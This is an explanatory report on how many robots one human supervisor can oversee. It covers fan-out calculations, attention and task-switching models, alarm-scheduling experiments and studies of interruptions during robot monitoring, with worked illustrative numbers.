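Engineers work out how many robots one person can look after by starting with the demands of a single robot. Its neglect time (NT) is how long it performs acceptably without attention. Its interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to restore it to acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use neglect time as a measure of the robot's autonomy and fan-out as one measure of the attention it demands.

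The derivation takes one step. If all robots are alike, each goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it. She can serve N robots as long as their interactions fit into one cycle:

N × IT ≤ NT + IT

Dividing by IT gives the largest possible team:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

The first term counts the other robots the supervisor can serve while one runs by itself, and the 1 counts that robot. In an example with made-up numbers, each robot runs for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, so the fan-out is 60/10 + 1 = 7. The supervisor spends 10 seconds on each of the seven robots in each 70-second cycle.

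That schedule leaves her no time to switch. If she also needs 5 seconds to get her bearings at each robot, every interaction takes 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60/15 + 1 = 5. She now spends a third of her working time getting her bearings.

Even five is too many if the robot's performance keeps falling while she does so. She then has to turn to it 5 seconds before its neglect time runs out, which leaves 55 seconds for the others. That gives 55/15 + 1 = 4.7, so in practice she can supervise four robots.

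A supervisor also has other work, including the monitoring task. Suppose watching the map, answering colleagues and remembering the gate take up 30 per cent of her time. That leaves 0.7 × 75 = 52.5 seconds of each 75-second cycle for reviews, enough for 3.5 interactions of 15 seconds, so she can supervise three robots.

| Illustrative assumptions | Calculation | Whole robots |
|---|---|---|
| No switch cost, no other work | 60/10 + 1 = 7 | 7 |
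| 5-second switch cost | 60/15 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| 5-second switch cost, starting before neglect time runs out | 55/15 + 1 = 4.7 | 4 |
| 5-second switch cost, 30 per cent of time on other work | 0.7 × 75/15 = 3.5 | 3 |

The calculation can also start from the number of robots. If the switch cost and other work stay the same, a supervisor of eight robots would need each one to run unattended for at least 156 seconds. A designer who cannot achieve that could try to shorten the reviews instead.

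A deferred intention can slow her down even if she does nothing about it. The officers in McGuire and Gutzwiller's experiment sorted badges 6 to 17 per cent more slowly while they had intentions to remember. Nobody has shown that reviews slow down by as much. But if remembering the gate call lengthened each 10-second review to 11.5 seconds, the fan-out with switch costs would fall from 5 to 4.6, and she would no longer have time for the fifth robot.

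Automation usually helps because it lengthens neglect time, but slower switches reduce the benefit. Suppose robots run unattended for 20 seconds at a time under manual control and 60 under automation, with 10-second interactions in both cases. Ignoring switch costs, automation raises the fan-out from 3 to 7. If each switch adds 2.5 seconds under manual control and 6.5 under automation, the fan-outs fall to 2.6 and 4.6. Automation then lets the supervisor handle about two more robots, rather than the four predicted without switch costs.

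### What the inputs hide

The correction may count the switch twice, because Crandall and Cummings's definition of interaction time already includes understanding the robot's situation. If timing began when the supervisor turned to the robot, the 10 seconds already include the 5, and the fan-out is still 7. If timing began when she opened the controls, knowing what was wrong, the correction is right. Crandall and Cummings also list a separate switching time, not included in interaction time, for deciding which robot to attend to next.

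A fixed 5 seconds is a simplification. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, mentions that Goodrich and others had earlier extended the formula to include switch costs, and found that these could be high and varied by task.

Neglect time, too, can vary for the same robot, because Crandall and colleagues define it by a performance threshold that somebody has to choose. If half speed is acceptable, neglect time is long and one person can run a large team, but the same robots need attention sooner if they must move at full speed. Neglect time is also shorter in cluttered surroundings with many possible routes, so a fan-out measured on an empty site could be badly wrong when the site is busy.

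When the robots in a team differ, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve all the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two delivery robots each run unattended for 60 seconds and then need 10 seconds of attention, while a window-cleaning robot runs for 15 seconds and needs 5. The team fails the test because serving both delivery robots takes 20 seconds and the cleaner can wait only 15. But the operator could return to the cleaner after each delivery robot, and then no robot would wait too long. The test assumes that she serves each robot once per cycle, so it may reject a team that she could manage in a better order, though she would have to switch more often.

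### Robots that have to wait

The formula also assumes that robots need attention one at a time, but real requests can coincide. If robots 2 and 6 both get stuck at noon and each needs 15 seconds, one of them waits 15 seconds before the supervisor looks at it.

Such waits grow quickly as she gets busier. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and each takes the same time S, the average wait is

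wait = S × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of her time that requests take up. With 15-second requests, the average wait is 7.5 seconds if she is busy half the time, 17.5 seconds at 70 per cent and 67.5 seconds at 90 per cent. The waits grow further if some requests take much longer than others. They would be shorter than this with a small team, because a robot that is already waiting can't send another request. But the general lesson holds for any team size: a supervisor whose reviews fill her whole day has robots standing idle for much of it.

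A robot that works for 60 seconds, waits for 17.5 and then takes 15 to serve spends about a fifth of its time waiting. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the robot while it waits. A delivery robot can be left parked beside a wall, for example, but not stopped on a crossing.

Crandall and Cummings distinguish this wait in a queue from the wait before the operator notices that a robot needs her and the wait during an interaction. The wait before she notices is the most relevant to a supervisor with an intention in mind. Extra staff or faster reviews would shorten the queue, but they would not help a robot that nobody knows is stuck. If looking for robot 5 at the dock takes her eyes off the rest of the map, other robots wait longer to be noticed, and the basic formula has no term for that wait.

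Waiting also helps explain a disagreement about what fan-out means. Crandall and colleagues present it as an upper limit on team size. But *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, through mathematical analysis and simulations, that the largest manageable team was always at least as large as fan-out. Its size depended on how much neglect and interaction times varied and on the order in which the operator served the robots. The two results need not conflict, because they may make different assumptions about what a robot is allowed to do while it waits. A supervisor can take on more robots if they can queue without harm than if she must leave spare time for unlucky delays so that none ever drops below the threshold. A calculated schedule also assumes that she follows it perfectly, which people seldom do.

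### When one robot affects another

All these calculations treat robots as independent, which Crandall and colleagues take to mean that one robot cannot do another's job and that its performance does not depend on how the others perform. On a delivery site both conditions can fail. If robot 4 stalls in a narrow passage, the three robots behind it stop too, and the supervisor receives four requests at once. She may be able to resolve all four by moving robot 4, so the workload could be lower than that of four separate problems. But if she reviews one of the robots behind it first, she wastes that review.

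Robots that can take over each other's jobs may be easier to manage than the formula predicts. In another experiment, Goodrich and colleagues measured how a robot's performance fell while people neglected it and rose while they attended to it. From these measurements they predicted how long 23 people would take to complete a task with three robots. People steered some robots directly and gave others a general area to go to. The predictions were close in mazes of low and moderate complexity, but in the most complex mazes, people who had to steer at least two robots directly finished sooner than predicted.

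They had spread the robots out and sent whichever one was nearest when a new goal appeared, ignoring goals that were far from any robot. The prediction assumed that they would guide each robot to its own goal in turn. Their method was possible only because any robot could go to any goal. A supervisor cannot use it if each robot carries its own parcel, as on the delivery site.

Operators also depart from the model in less helpful ways. Whetten and colleagues note that the model requires a person who leaves a robot at exactly the right moment and returns exactly when its performance reaches the lower limit. Real operators stay a little longer to make sure, which takes time from the other robots, or come back late because something else distracted them.

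### What a ratio says about workload

Companies and researchers often describe a system by the number of robots per operator. Whetten and colleagues cite examples ranging from two or three people controlling one robot to one person controlling 12 to 16. They report that high ratios of robots to operators depend above all on how well the robots control themselves, navigate and manage their equipment.

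A supervisor's workload depends on how often the robots request help as well as on the ratio of robots to supervisors. Suppose two sites each assign eight robots to a supervisor, and every request takes 15 seconds, including the switch. At the first site, each robot requests help once an hour, so requests occupy the supervisor for two minutes an hour and her main difficulty is staying alert. At the second, each robot requests help every two minutes, so requests take up all the supervisor's time and she has no time to look at the map.

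It also doesn't show how many of the robots she is actually using. Whetten and colleagues had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, either alone or in pairs, and counted every 30 seconds how many robots each person was actively controlling. People working alone had six robots available and controlled an average of 3.47, while people in pairs controlled an average of 2.19 each. A harder version added eight robots that searched for mines outdoors, for a total of 14. People in pairs again controlled over a third fewer robots each than people working alone, but they answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander and reported less mental work and time pressure.

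Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out need not mean worse performance, but pairs were less efficient per person. People working alone found an average of 28 mines, while pairs found only 30.5 between them. The researchers think this is because the remaining mines were harder to find. The clearest benefit of adding a second person was that both people had attention to spare for a message from somebody else. A site that set its staffing by robots per operator would miss that benefit, because the ratio doesn't measure spare attention.

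## How do supervisors choose what to attend to next?

A supervisor must keep deciding which robot to look at and, separately, which task to work on. She may turn to the map to monitor the team while still thinking about robot 3's route, and could then easily overlook a stalled robot in front of her. Researchers have therefore built one model of where supervisors look and another of which task they work on.

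### Where the eyes go

*Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) describes SEEV, an established model of visual scanning named after four properties of each area of a display.

- Salience is how strongly the area catches the eye. A flashing request is salient, but an icon that has stopped moving is not.
- Effort is the work of moving the eyes there from where they are now. A second screen takes more effort than the next icon.
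- Expectancy is how likely the person is to find new information there. A robot crossing a crowded courtyard gives her more news than one at its charger.
- Value is the importance of a task multiplied by how relevant the area is to it.

In the SEEV model, salience, expectancy and value draw a supervisor's eyes to an area, while the effort of moving them keeps them where they are. A simulation based on the model recalculates a score for every area about three times a second. The probability that the supervisor looks at an area next, including the one already in view, is proportional to its score. If the map scores 6, an open plan 3 and the list of requests 1, the next look has a 60 per cent chance of going to the map.

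The model can also show where a person should look, which depends on expectancy and value. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a robot in the courtyard has stalled since the supervisor last looked, and missing the stall would do 2 units of harm. For a robot beside a road, the chance is 2 per cent and the harm 20 units. The expected harm is 0.2 units in the courtyard and 0.4 beside the road, so she should check the robot beside the road first, although she will usually find nothing wrong there. Wickens and colleagues cite studies in which experts, including operating-theatre nurses, came closer to this kind of ideal than less skilled people did. These studies support SEEV more strongly as a standard for good scanning than as a way to forecast where a particular supervisor will look.

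### Which task she takes up

The same paper introduces the Strategic Task Overload Management model (STOM), which applies when someone has too many tasks and can do only one at a time. At each step, the person either stays with the current task or switches to one that is waiting. The researchers looked for evidence on each part of the model in 31 earlier experiments.

| Property | A waiting task attracts more if | The current task holds more if | Evidence in the 2015 review |
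|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of switching | (favours staying) | (favours staying) | people stayed about 60% of the time |
| Difficulty | it is easy | no effect assumed | people chose the easier task 63% of the time |
| Salience | its signal is noticeable | does not apply | sounds had a 12% advantage over visual signals, and visual reminders 28% over none |
| Priority | it is important | it is important | three studies, with mixed results |
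| Interest | it is engaging | it is engaging | one direct study, of people choosing search databases |

The tendency to stay on the current task has the most support, with 25 estimates and a range of uncertainty around the average of only 58 to 62 per cent. In many of these experiments, people were told to do two simple tasks equally often and in a random order, which would have meant switching half the time. They switched less often than that, presumably because switching takes effort.

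A deferred intention such as the gate call has no signal of its own, so it is less salient than requests that flash. STOM may still overestimate the chance that the supervisor will turn to it, because the model assumes she has every waiting task in mind, and she may have forgotten the call.

### Map or review?

Suppose a supervisor is watching the map when robot 3 sends a request. Each task scores +1 for a property that favours it and −1 for a property that counts against it. Watching the map is important but dull. Reviewing the request is less important, because robot 3 has stopped in a safe place, but it is easy and more interesting.

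| | Priority | Interest | Salience | Ease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map (current task) | +1 | −1 | – | – | 0 |
| Review, flashing request | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Review, plain line in a list | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If two tasks are equally attractive, a 60 per cent tendency to stay means that the odds of switching are 2 to 3, or 0.67. The 2015 paper does not establish how much each point should change those odds, so this example assumes that each point multiplies or divides them by 1.5. The flashing request is 2 points ahead of the map, so the odds are 0.67 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, which gives her a 60 per cent chance of opening the plan. If the request is only a line in a list, the totals are equal and the chance is 40 per cent.

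Now suppose she has opened the plan and robot 6 stalls. The review is interesting but not very important, so it scores 0 as the current task. The map gets +1 for priority, −1 for interest and −1 because a stalled icon is easy to overlook. If its difficulty scores 0, its total is −1. The odds of switching back are 0.67 / 1.5 = 0.44, a chance of 31 per cent. With these invented scores, she is more likely to leave the map for the less important task than to switch back to the map.

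These are chances for a single decision, and the model does not make clear how often she makes one. Wickens and colleagues suggest a step of about 0.7 seconds, the shortest time that pilots in a flight simulation spent on any task. But if she had a 40 per cent chance of leaving at every step, she would stay with a task for 1.75 seconds on average, which is obviously less than a real review lasts. She would complete fewer than one in a million 20-second reviews without leaving. The experiments behind the 60 per cent figure mostly used tasks that took a second or less, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack data on how the tendency to stay changes with time.

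People can also stay on one task for much too long. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2016), in *The role of time on task in multi-task management*, link extreme resistance to switching with cognitive tunnelling, in which a person focuses on one task and neglects the others. The 2015 paper gives the example of an airliner that crashed in the Everglades after its pilots became so absorbed in a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped checking their altitude.

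### How well the model predicts

*Workload overload modeling*, by Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, describes an early test of STOM in which people switched freely among four tasks from a standard test battery: tracking a target, managing resources, watching gauges and answering radio messages. According to *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, by Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues, people consistently preferred the easier tasks. Interest and salience mattered less, and priority seemed to have little influence.

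Zabala (2020) re-examined the model using the same battery and an eye tracker. Difficulty affected how people switched and how long they spent on a task, while priority again had little or no effect on switching. Eye movements did not match the model's predictions for interest or priority.

The experiment by Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues is closer to robot supervision. More than 50 students looked after a simulated spacecraft's air supply while moving an astronaut on the end of a robotic arm. Some steered the arm by hand. Others supervised an autopilot but still had to slow the arm at corners, watch for hazards and change camera views. Everyone had to stop the arm if the air supply needed more than a glance. A decision aid helped them repair faults in the air supply for six trials, then failed without warning on the seventh.

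People looked at the arm less when the autopilot was steering it, even though the experimenters had told them both tasks were equally important. During a fault in the air supply, students with the autopilot spent 73 per cent of their looking time on the air supply system, and 83 per cent on the trial without the decision aid. These figures come from a head tracker, so they show which screen people faced but not exactly where they looked.

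The researchers then asked participants to rate the tasks on the model's properties and used the ratings to predict how people had divided their time. Across eight conditions, the predictions correlated with the observed shares at 0.979. That is a remarkably close fit, but the researchers adjusted the model after seeing the data. The original formula was

attractiveness = priority + interest + salience − difficulty

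The researchers dropped priority from the model and reversed the sign of difficulty, so that a harder task became more attractive. They adjusted the model to eight results and then tested it on the same eight, so it should fit them well. It also made the same prediction for both monitoring periods with each version of the arm, so there were only six different predictions. Some of the ratings were estimates. Only 11 people rated interest and salience separately for monitoring and for repair, and nobody gave a separate difficulty rating for the trial without the aid.

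Participants in the experiment were told that both tasks had equal priority, so their preference for one provides little evidence about the effect of priority. Priority also had little effect in the test battery, where this limitation does not apply. Wickens and colleagues suggest that people experience a task's difficulty and interest as they work, but learn its priority from instructions beforehand and get no reminder.

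They explain the change of sign by saying that people choose the easier of two waiting tasks but are slow to leave a hard one once they have started it. This experiment had only two tasks, so there was never more than one waiting. The researchers trace the second half of the explanation to the 2015 review, but that review had found too few studies to estimate the effect and assumed there was none. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) includes slowness to leave a hard task among STOM's predictions. Another, simpler explanation is that hard tasks take longer to do. A person steering a robotic arm by hand has to watch it more than a person using an autopilot, even if she is willing to leave it.

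If the distinction is right, our supervisor would deal with easy requests first, and a difficult review would keep her from the map longest. But the close fit in the robot-arm experiment is for the share of time spent on each task over several minutes. We could know that she will spend 70 per cent of her time on the map and still not know whether she will look up from a plan when robot 6 stalls. In *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM) for Predicting Multi-Task Management*, Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017) consider the model useful for prediction but say that newer work has uncovered uncertainties.

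### Should software choose?

A supervisor who picks tasks because they are easy or noticeable may delay more urgent ones. *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which people overestimated their abilities and failed to find the best order for serving a team of robots. Software that knew the state of every robot could work out a better order.

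Having software choose which robot a supervisor attends to next would help only if she can follow its choices as efficiently as her own. Lewis, Chien and colleagues call this assumption the attention-scheduling hypothesis in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*.

They tested it in the simulated search for disaster victims described earlier, in which operators marked each victim on a map. The robots followed set paths through an office building. At certain points a robot failed, and the operator had to steer it to the next point on its path, where it could carry on alone. Finding victims was the main task, and repairing robots was secondary. Each session lasted 15 minutes, and every participant worked under all three conditions.

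### Six robots and equal failures

In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots. One condition had no alarms, so operators had to notice failures from the map and the camera pictures. In the second, a panel showed the state of every robot. In the third, the panel showed one failed robot at a time in order of arrival (first-in-first-out), and the next alarm appeared only after the operator had dealt with the current one. She could also declare a robot dead if she could not free it.

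All the failures were equally hard to repair, so repair order should not have mattered. If the attention-scheduling hypothesis was right, a first-in-first-out queue should have worked as well as showing every alarm.

The total times in the table are much longer than they would be for one robot or victim, because delays for several robots or victims could accumulate at the same time.

| | No alarms | All alarms | First-in-first-out |
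|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay before selecting failed robots (s) | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 |
| Total delay before selecting robots with a victim in view (s) | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 |
| Total neglect time (s) | 1,629 | 1,741 | 1,887 |

The conditions did not differ reliably in the area searched, the number of victims found or overall workload. People with all the alarms reached failed robots sooner than people with none, and reached robots with a victim in view sooner than people in either of the other conditions. The first-in-first-out condition led to longer neglect than the condition with no alarms.

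The longer delay in reaching victims under first-in-first-out is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .041) and the researchers compared many measures. The two alarm conditions did not differ significantly in neglect time.

It is unclear whether people marked victims faster with all alarms or with none. After selecting a robot with a victim in view, they took an average of 17.6 seconds to mark the victim with all alarms, 16 with first-in-first-out and 14.9 with none, yet the paper's own summary lists all alarms as faster than none. The discrepancy matters because the researchers treat this time as a sign of how well operators understood the robot's surroundings.

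### Eight robots and unequal failures

In the second experiment, another 30 people each supervised eight robots, which could fail in four ways. A robot could get stuck, respond to commands 2 to 3 seconds late, send a frozen camera picture or stop updating its position on the map. In a pretest with ten people, map failures took longest to repair, while stuck robots and frozen cameras were quickest. These differences gave software a better chance to help than in the first experiment, because it could present the failure with the shortest expected repair first, a rule called shortest-job-first.

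Suppose robots 2, 5 and 6 fail together and need 60, 20 and 10 seconds of repair. If the supervisor repairs them in that order, they wait 0, 60 and 80 seconds, an average of 47. If she repairs the quickest first, the waits are 0, 10 and 30 seconds, an average of 13. Both orders take 90 seconds, but the second gets two robots running again after 30 seconds, while the first gets none. However, robot 2 may wait a long time if short jobs keep arriving.

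Lewis and colleagues compared shortest-job-first with first-in-first-out and with a panel that showed all the alarms. Shortest-job-first should have done best if software could direct attention without loss, unless operators who saw all the alarms were following the same rule themselves.

| | All alarms | First-in-first-out | Shortest-job-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot failures repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
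| Victims in view but missed | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False or duplicate victim marks | 1.13 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking its victim (s) | 389 | 583 | 478 |
| Distance the robots travelled (m) | 321 | 293 | 310 |

The conditions again did not differ in the number of victims found or the distance travelled. People with all the alarms repaired more robots than people with first-in-first-out (p = .003) and marked victims faster (p = .002), but they missed the most victims and reported the most frustration. Overall workload was about the same in every condition.

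Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing among alarms took attention away from looking for victims. A simpler explanation may be that people missed more victims with all the alarms because more came into view. Every victim in view was either found or missed, so if people found about as many in each condition but missed four more with all the alarms, about four more must have come into view. People may have seen more of the building through their robots because they repaired more failures. The robots did travel slightly further, though that difference could be chance.

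The main evidence against the hypothesis is that shortest-job-first, a better order than first-in-first-out, did not bring the expected improvement over all alarms. It produced no more repairs, and people marked victims more slowly, although this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .061). The disadvantages of first-in-first-out do not refute the hypothesis on their own, because it was a poor order for repairs of unequal length.

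### Why was following harder?

Lewis and colleagues offer several explanations. People may switch less efficiently when they have not chosen to switch. They may have disagreed with the software and ignored it. Or the software may have sent them to distant robots, whose surroundings they had to learn afresh. People choosing for themselves could have moved between neighbouring robots with the same landmarks in view.

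In their companion paper, Lewis and colleagues tested the last explanation by measuring the straight-line distance between each robot an operator selected and the previous one. With six robots, the average was 23.1 map units when operators saw all the alarms and 22.7 with first-in-first-out. With eight robots, it was 42.6 with all alarms, 45.4 with first-in-first-out and 43.0 with shortest-job-first. Neither experiment showed a reliable difference between the alarm conditions, so operators who could choose did not choose nearer robots.

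This makes distance an unlikely explanation, though the measure was rough. It included people's moves to look at victims as well as to repair robots, which could have hidden a difference in the repairs alone. Two robots on either side of an office wall are also close together but share no view.

The one-at-a-time panels removed information as well as choice. The panel did not show an operator which other robots had failed until she had dealt with the current one, so she could not plan ahead. A fairer test of whether people can follow directions would show all the alarms and highlight a recommended robot. If people still did worse than with the plain list, the recommendation would be the problem.

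### The case for scheduling

Shortest-job-first scheduling did better when compared with first-in-first-out. It led to fewer false marks (p = .012) and possibly more repairs (p = .057), but also to more missed victims. It was not the worst of the three conditions on any measure in the table, and people found it less frustrating than seeing all the alarms. So the order that software imposes can matter, although a good order did not make up for losing the full list.

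Lewis and colleagues think scheduling might help more when it becomes harder to choose which robot to attend to. A person can compare eight robots on a panel, but with forty she might spend longer choosing a robot than repairing it.

Chien and colleagues compared shortest-job-first with a full list in a system that sometimes failed to detect robots' failures. They conclude that shortest-job-first gave stable performance on both finding targets and repairing robots, however reliable the system was. This stability is useful, but it doesn't necessarily mean that performance was high.

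### Inferring when to switch

A queue records which robots have failed but not what the operator is doing. If software could detect that she was in the middle of a difficult judgement, it might delay a request that could wait. Chien and colleagues took a step towards this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring hidden states from a sequence of observed actions. They point out that an operator may take the same action for different reasons, such as shutting a robot down because it has finished its job or because it is no longer fit to do it.

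Suppose the software starts with equal probabilities that our supervisor is watching the team or repairing a robot. She then enlarges robot 6's camera picture. If people do this in 20 per cent of their actions while watching and 60 per cent while repairing, the chance that she is repairing rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. The model also includes how likely people are to switch between states, so each further action refines the estimate.

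Chien and colleagues found that operators' inferred states differed between the two kinds of queue and between levels of reliability. They used the model to understand operators' behaviour and present it as a guide to designing aids. An assistant that used these inferred states to time its requests would need a separate test, because a wrong inference could interrupt the operator at a bad moment or leave a robot waiting unnecessarily.

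A much simpler assistant uses a timer to prompt supervisors to move on. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey had 24 pairs of people each search a simulated building with 24 robots. In some pairs, each person controlled 12 robots, and in others both people could control all 24. Each pair worked without prompts in one session. In another, a beep and a message suggested moving on after 30 seconds with one robot. In a third, the software also switched the person to a randomly chosen robot if they had not moved on 5 seconds later. The researchers chose 30 seconds partly because earlier work on visual search had shown that the chance of finding a target declined after about 26 seconds.

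Prompts did not change how many victims people found or missed, but they did affect how quickly people with their own 12 robots marked victims on the map. After a victim appeared, this took an average of 88 seconds with suggestions, 103 without prompts and 129 with forced switches. The three conditions differed reliably as a group (p = .024), but this does not show that suggestions were better than no prompts. Gao and colleagues think that forced switches interrupted people's work and made them spend time reorienting. When two people shared all the robots, prompts had no reliable effect on this time, perhaps because one person could attend to a victim while the other was busy.

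The forced switch was a harsh test of software control because it chose the next robot at random, regardless of whether the person had nearly finished. A better assistant would need to judge which robot should come next and when to switch. It would also need information about work outside its own queue. If a colleague asks the supervisor in person to call the gate when robot 5 reaches the dock, the software has no record of the request and could send her to robot 3 at that moment.

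## How much does a second task lower the quality of oversight?

To learn how a second task affects oversight, researchers have to measure what happens to the robots. If robot 6 stalls while the supervisor is reading robot 3's plan, the harm depends mainly on how long robot 6 stays stuck. Researchers can't work that out from her reading speed or her own account of how busy she was.

Four outcomes cover most of what matters at the delivery site.

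- Faults detected: the share of stalled or stray robots that she notices at all.
- Fault duration: the time from when a robot goes wrong until it works again, including the time before she notices.
- Needless interventions: how often she takes over a robot that would have managed by itself.
- Decisions about plans: how often she accepts the sound ones and rejects the flawed ones.

Improving one outcome can worsen another. If a supervisor takes over at the first sign of trouble, faults will end quickly, but she will also interrupt many robots that were only waiting for a pedestrian.

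Measuring these outcomes requires knowing which robots really had a fault. Experimenters know because they plant the faults themselves. A working site usually learns only of the faults that somebody noticed, so its records overstate the share of faults the supervisor detects. Needless interventions are even harder to count, because once she has taken over a robot, nobody can see what it would have done otherwise.

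### Missing flaws or letting them pass

If the supervisor rejects fewer flawed plans after taking on a second task, she may have become worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones, or she may now want stronger grounds before she rejects anything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, lets researchers separate these two changes by counting both the flawed plans she rejects (hits) and the sound plans she rejects (false alarms).

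In this invented example, she reviews 100 flawed and 100 sound plans in each condition.

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Second task, more reluctant to reject | 69 | 7 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Second task, worse at telling plans apart | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0 |

The two measures are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

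c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. A higher d′ means she distinguishes the plans better. A positive c means she leans towards accepting them. This bias towards one answer differs from response caution.

She misses 31 flawed plans in each of the lower two rows. In the middle row, she could return to 84 hits and 16 false alarms by rejecting plans more readily. In the bottom row, however, she could return to 84 hits only by also rejecting about half of the sound plans.

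Leaning towards acceptance can also be sensible. Suppose only 20 plans in 1,000 are flawed. At the rates in the top row, she would reject 17 flawed plans and 157 sound ones. At the rates in the middle row, she would reject 14 flawed plans and 69 sound ones, letting three more flawed plans through but making 88 fewer needless rejections. That is worthwhile if a flawed plan makes a parcel late, but not if it sends a robot into traffic.

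The method suits reviews better than watching the map because each review ends in one of two answers. Watching the map provides no natural count of the times she could have raised a false alarm but didn't, though researchers can still report false alarms per hour.

### Four robots, nine robots

*On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks* (Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how well people detect faults in a simulated robot team. The 39 participants, who had never used a robot monitoring display, watched videos from the cameras of either four or nine wheeled robots driving around a building. The researchers planted faults in which a robot stopped, drove in circles on the spot, or turned from side to side without moving forward. Each fault lasted at least 20 seconds, and 30 on average. Participants could fix a fault by selecting the robot and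 pressing a button to report it.

Everyone monitored for two minutes in each of three conditions, one of which had no interruptions. In the other two, a notification appeared after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring. Clicking it opened another screen, where people either answered questions about a video of a possibly faulty robot or retyped a message of up to 85 characters to colleagues. They then resumed monitoring until the next notification, so a person would have had about four interruptions in each of these two conditions. The questions resemble our supervisor's plan reviews, and the messages resemble her other daily tasks.

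Most people with four robots reported over 70 per cent of the faults in all three conditions. People with nine robots reported a smaller share and took longer, and neither difference was plausibly due to chance. Reporting a fault took only a moment, so under the fan-out formula, which counts the time spent serving robots, one person could easily have supervised nine, but the participants had difficulty noticing the faults.

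Interruptions made no detectable difference to the share of faults people reported (p = .81) or to their response times (p = .95). But people rated their workload higher with fault questions, and higher still with messages. With nine robots, the increase from fault questions alone could be due to chance. People also rated messages harder than fault questions to switch to (by 2.8 points on a 20-point scale) and to come back from (by 3.2 points).

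Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, found a similar mismatch when a robot interrupted a human teammate to ask about the person's task. People rated the interrupting robot as significantly less helpful, but their performance on a secondary task worsened only slightly. However, they were doing their own work rather than looking for faults in the robot.

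### When the clock starts

In the study by Dahiya and colleagues, if a robot developed a fault during an interruption, the response clock started only when the participant went back to monitoring. The response times therefore do not measure how long faults lasted. The researchers chose this rule so that time spent on the interruption would not count as slow responding, and they acknowledge that it may partly explain why interruptions had no effect.

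Suppose robot 6 stalls while the supervisor is typing a message. She finishes 15 seconds later, returns to the robots and reports the stall after another 10 seconds. Robot 6 was stuck for 25 seconds, but her response time is 10 seconds because it is measured from when she returned to the robots.

Suppose that ten faults occur in a session, and she reports each one 10 seconds after she is able to see it. If four of them begin 15 seconds before she finishes a message, the average fault lasts 10 + (4 × 15)/10 = 16 seconds. Her average response time is still 10 seconds, the same as it would be without messages. A manager who wanted to know whether robots stand idle for longer would need the average fault duration.

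Response time also partly reflects the detection rate, because when a participant never reported a fault, the researchers entered the fault's whole duration as the response time. If someone reports half of the faults after 10 seconds and misses the other half, which last 30 seconds each, her average is 20 seconds, even though each of her reports took only 10. Part of the longer response time with nine robots therefore comes from missed faults, which the detection rate already counts.

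The null result does suggest, more narrowly, that people who returned to the robots found faults about as well as if they had never left. Any trouble resuming the monitoring task would have shown up in their response times, so it was probably small. Dahiya and colleagues suggest this is because the faults were visible in what a robot was doing at that moment, so participants had little to remember. Our supervisor could see a robot driving in circles as soon as she looked, but to notice that robot 7 had taken the wrong turning, she would have to remember where she had sent it. An interruption could do more harm in that case.

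Even this narrower conclusion is uncertain. At the fault rate in the videos, a person with four robots would have seen about five faults in two minutes, so missing one more would lower their score by 20 percentage points. Such a coarse measure could easily hide a modest effect, and Dahiya and colleagues go too far in concluding that performance "does not differ". They do not report how many healthy robots people marked as faulty, so a change in bias could also have hidden a loss of sensitivity. Robots were in a fault state for almost 30 per cent of the time, which left participants little chance to become bored or to assume that all was well.

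### Following a ball while a robot works

Some second tasks run alongside the supervision instead of interrupting it. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 college students supervised a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves and, at the same time, tried to keep the cursor inside a moving ball on a second screen.

Each student did 60 trials. In half of them, an obstacle stood between the robot and the item. When it worked alone, the robot succeeded in 75 per cent of these hard trials and 96 per cent of the easy ones. Sometimes it asked for help, and the student had to steer it with a joystick. Otherwise the student could take over or let it work. The ball task ended once the cursor had spent 5 seconds in total inside the ball. The score was 5 seconds as a percentage of the time taken, so the target of 75 per cent meant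 finishing within 6.7 seconds.

The students scored an average of 89 per cent with a slow ball and 82 per cent with a faster one. They missed the 75 per cent target whenever they took over from the robot. Intervening therefore immediately hurt their performance on the other task, as it does for a supervisor whose other work waits while she steers a robot.

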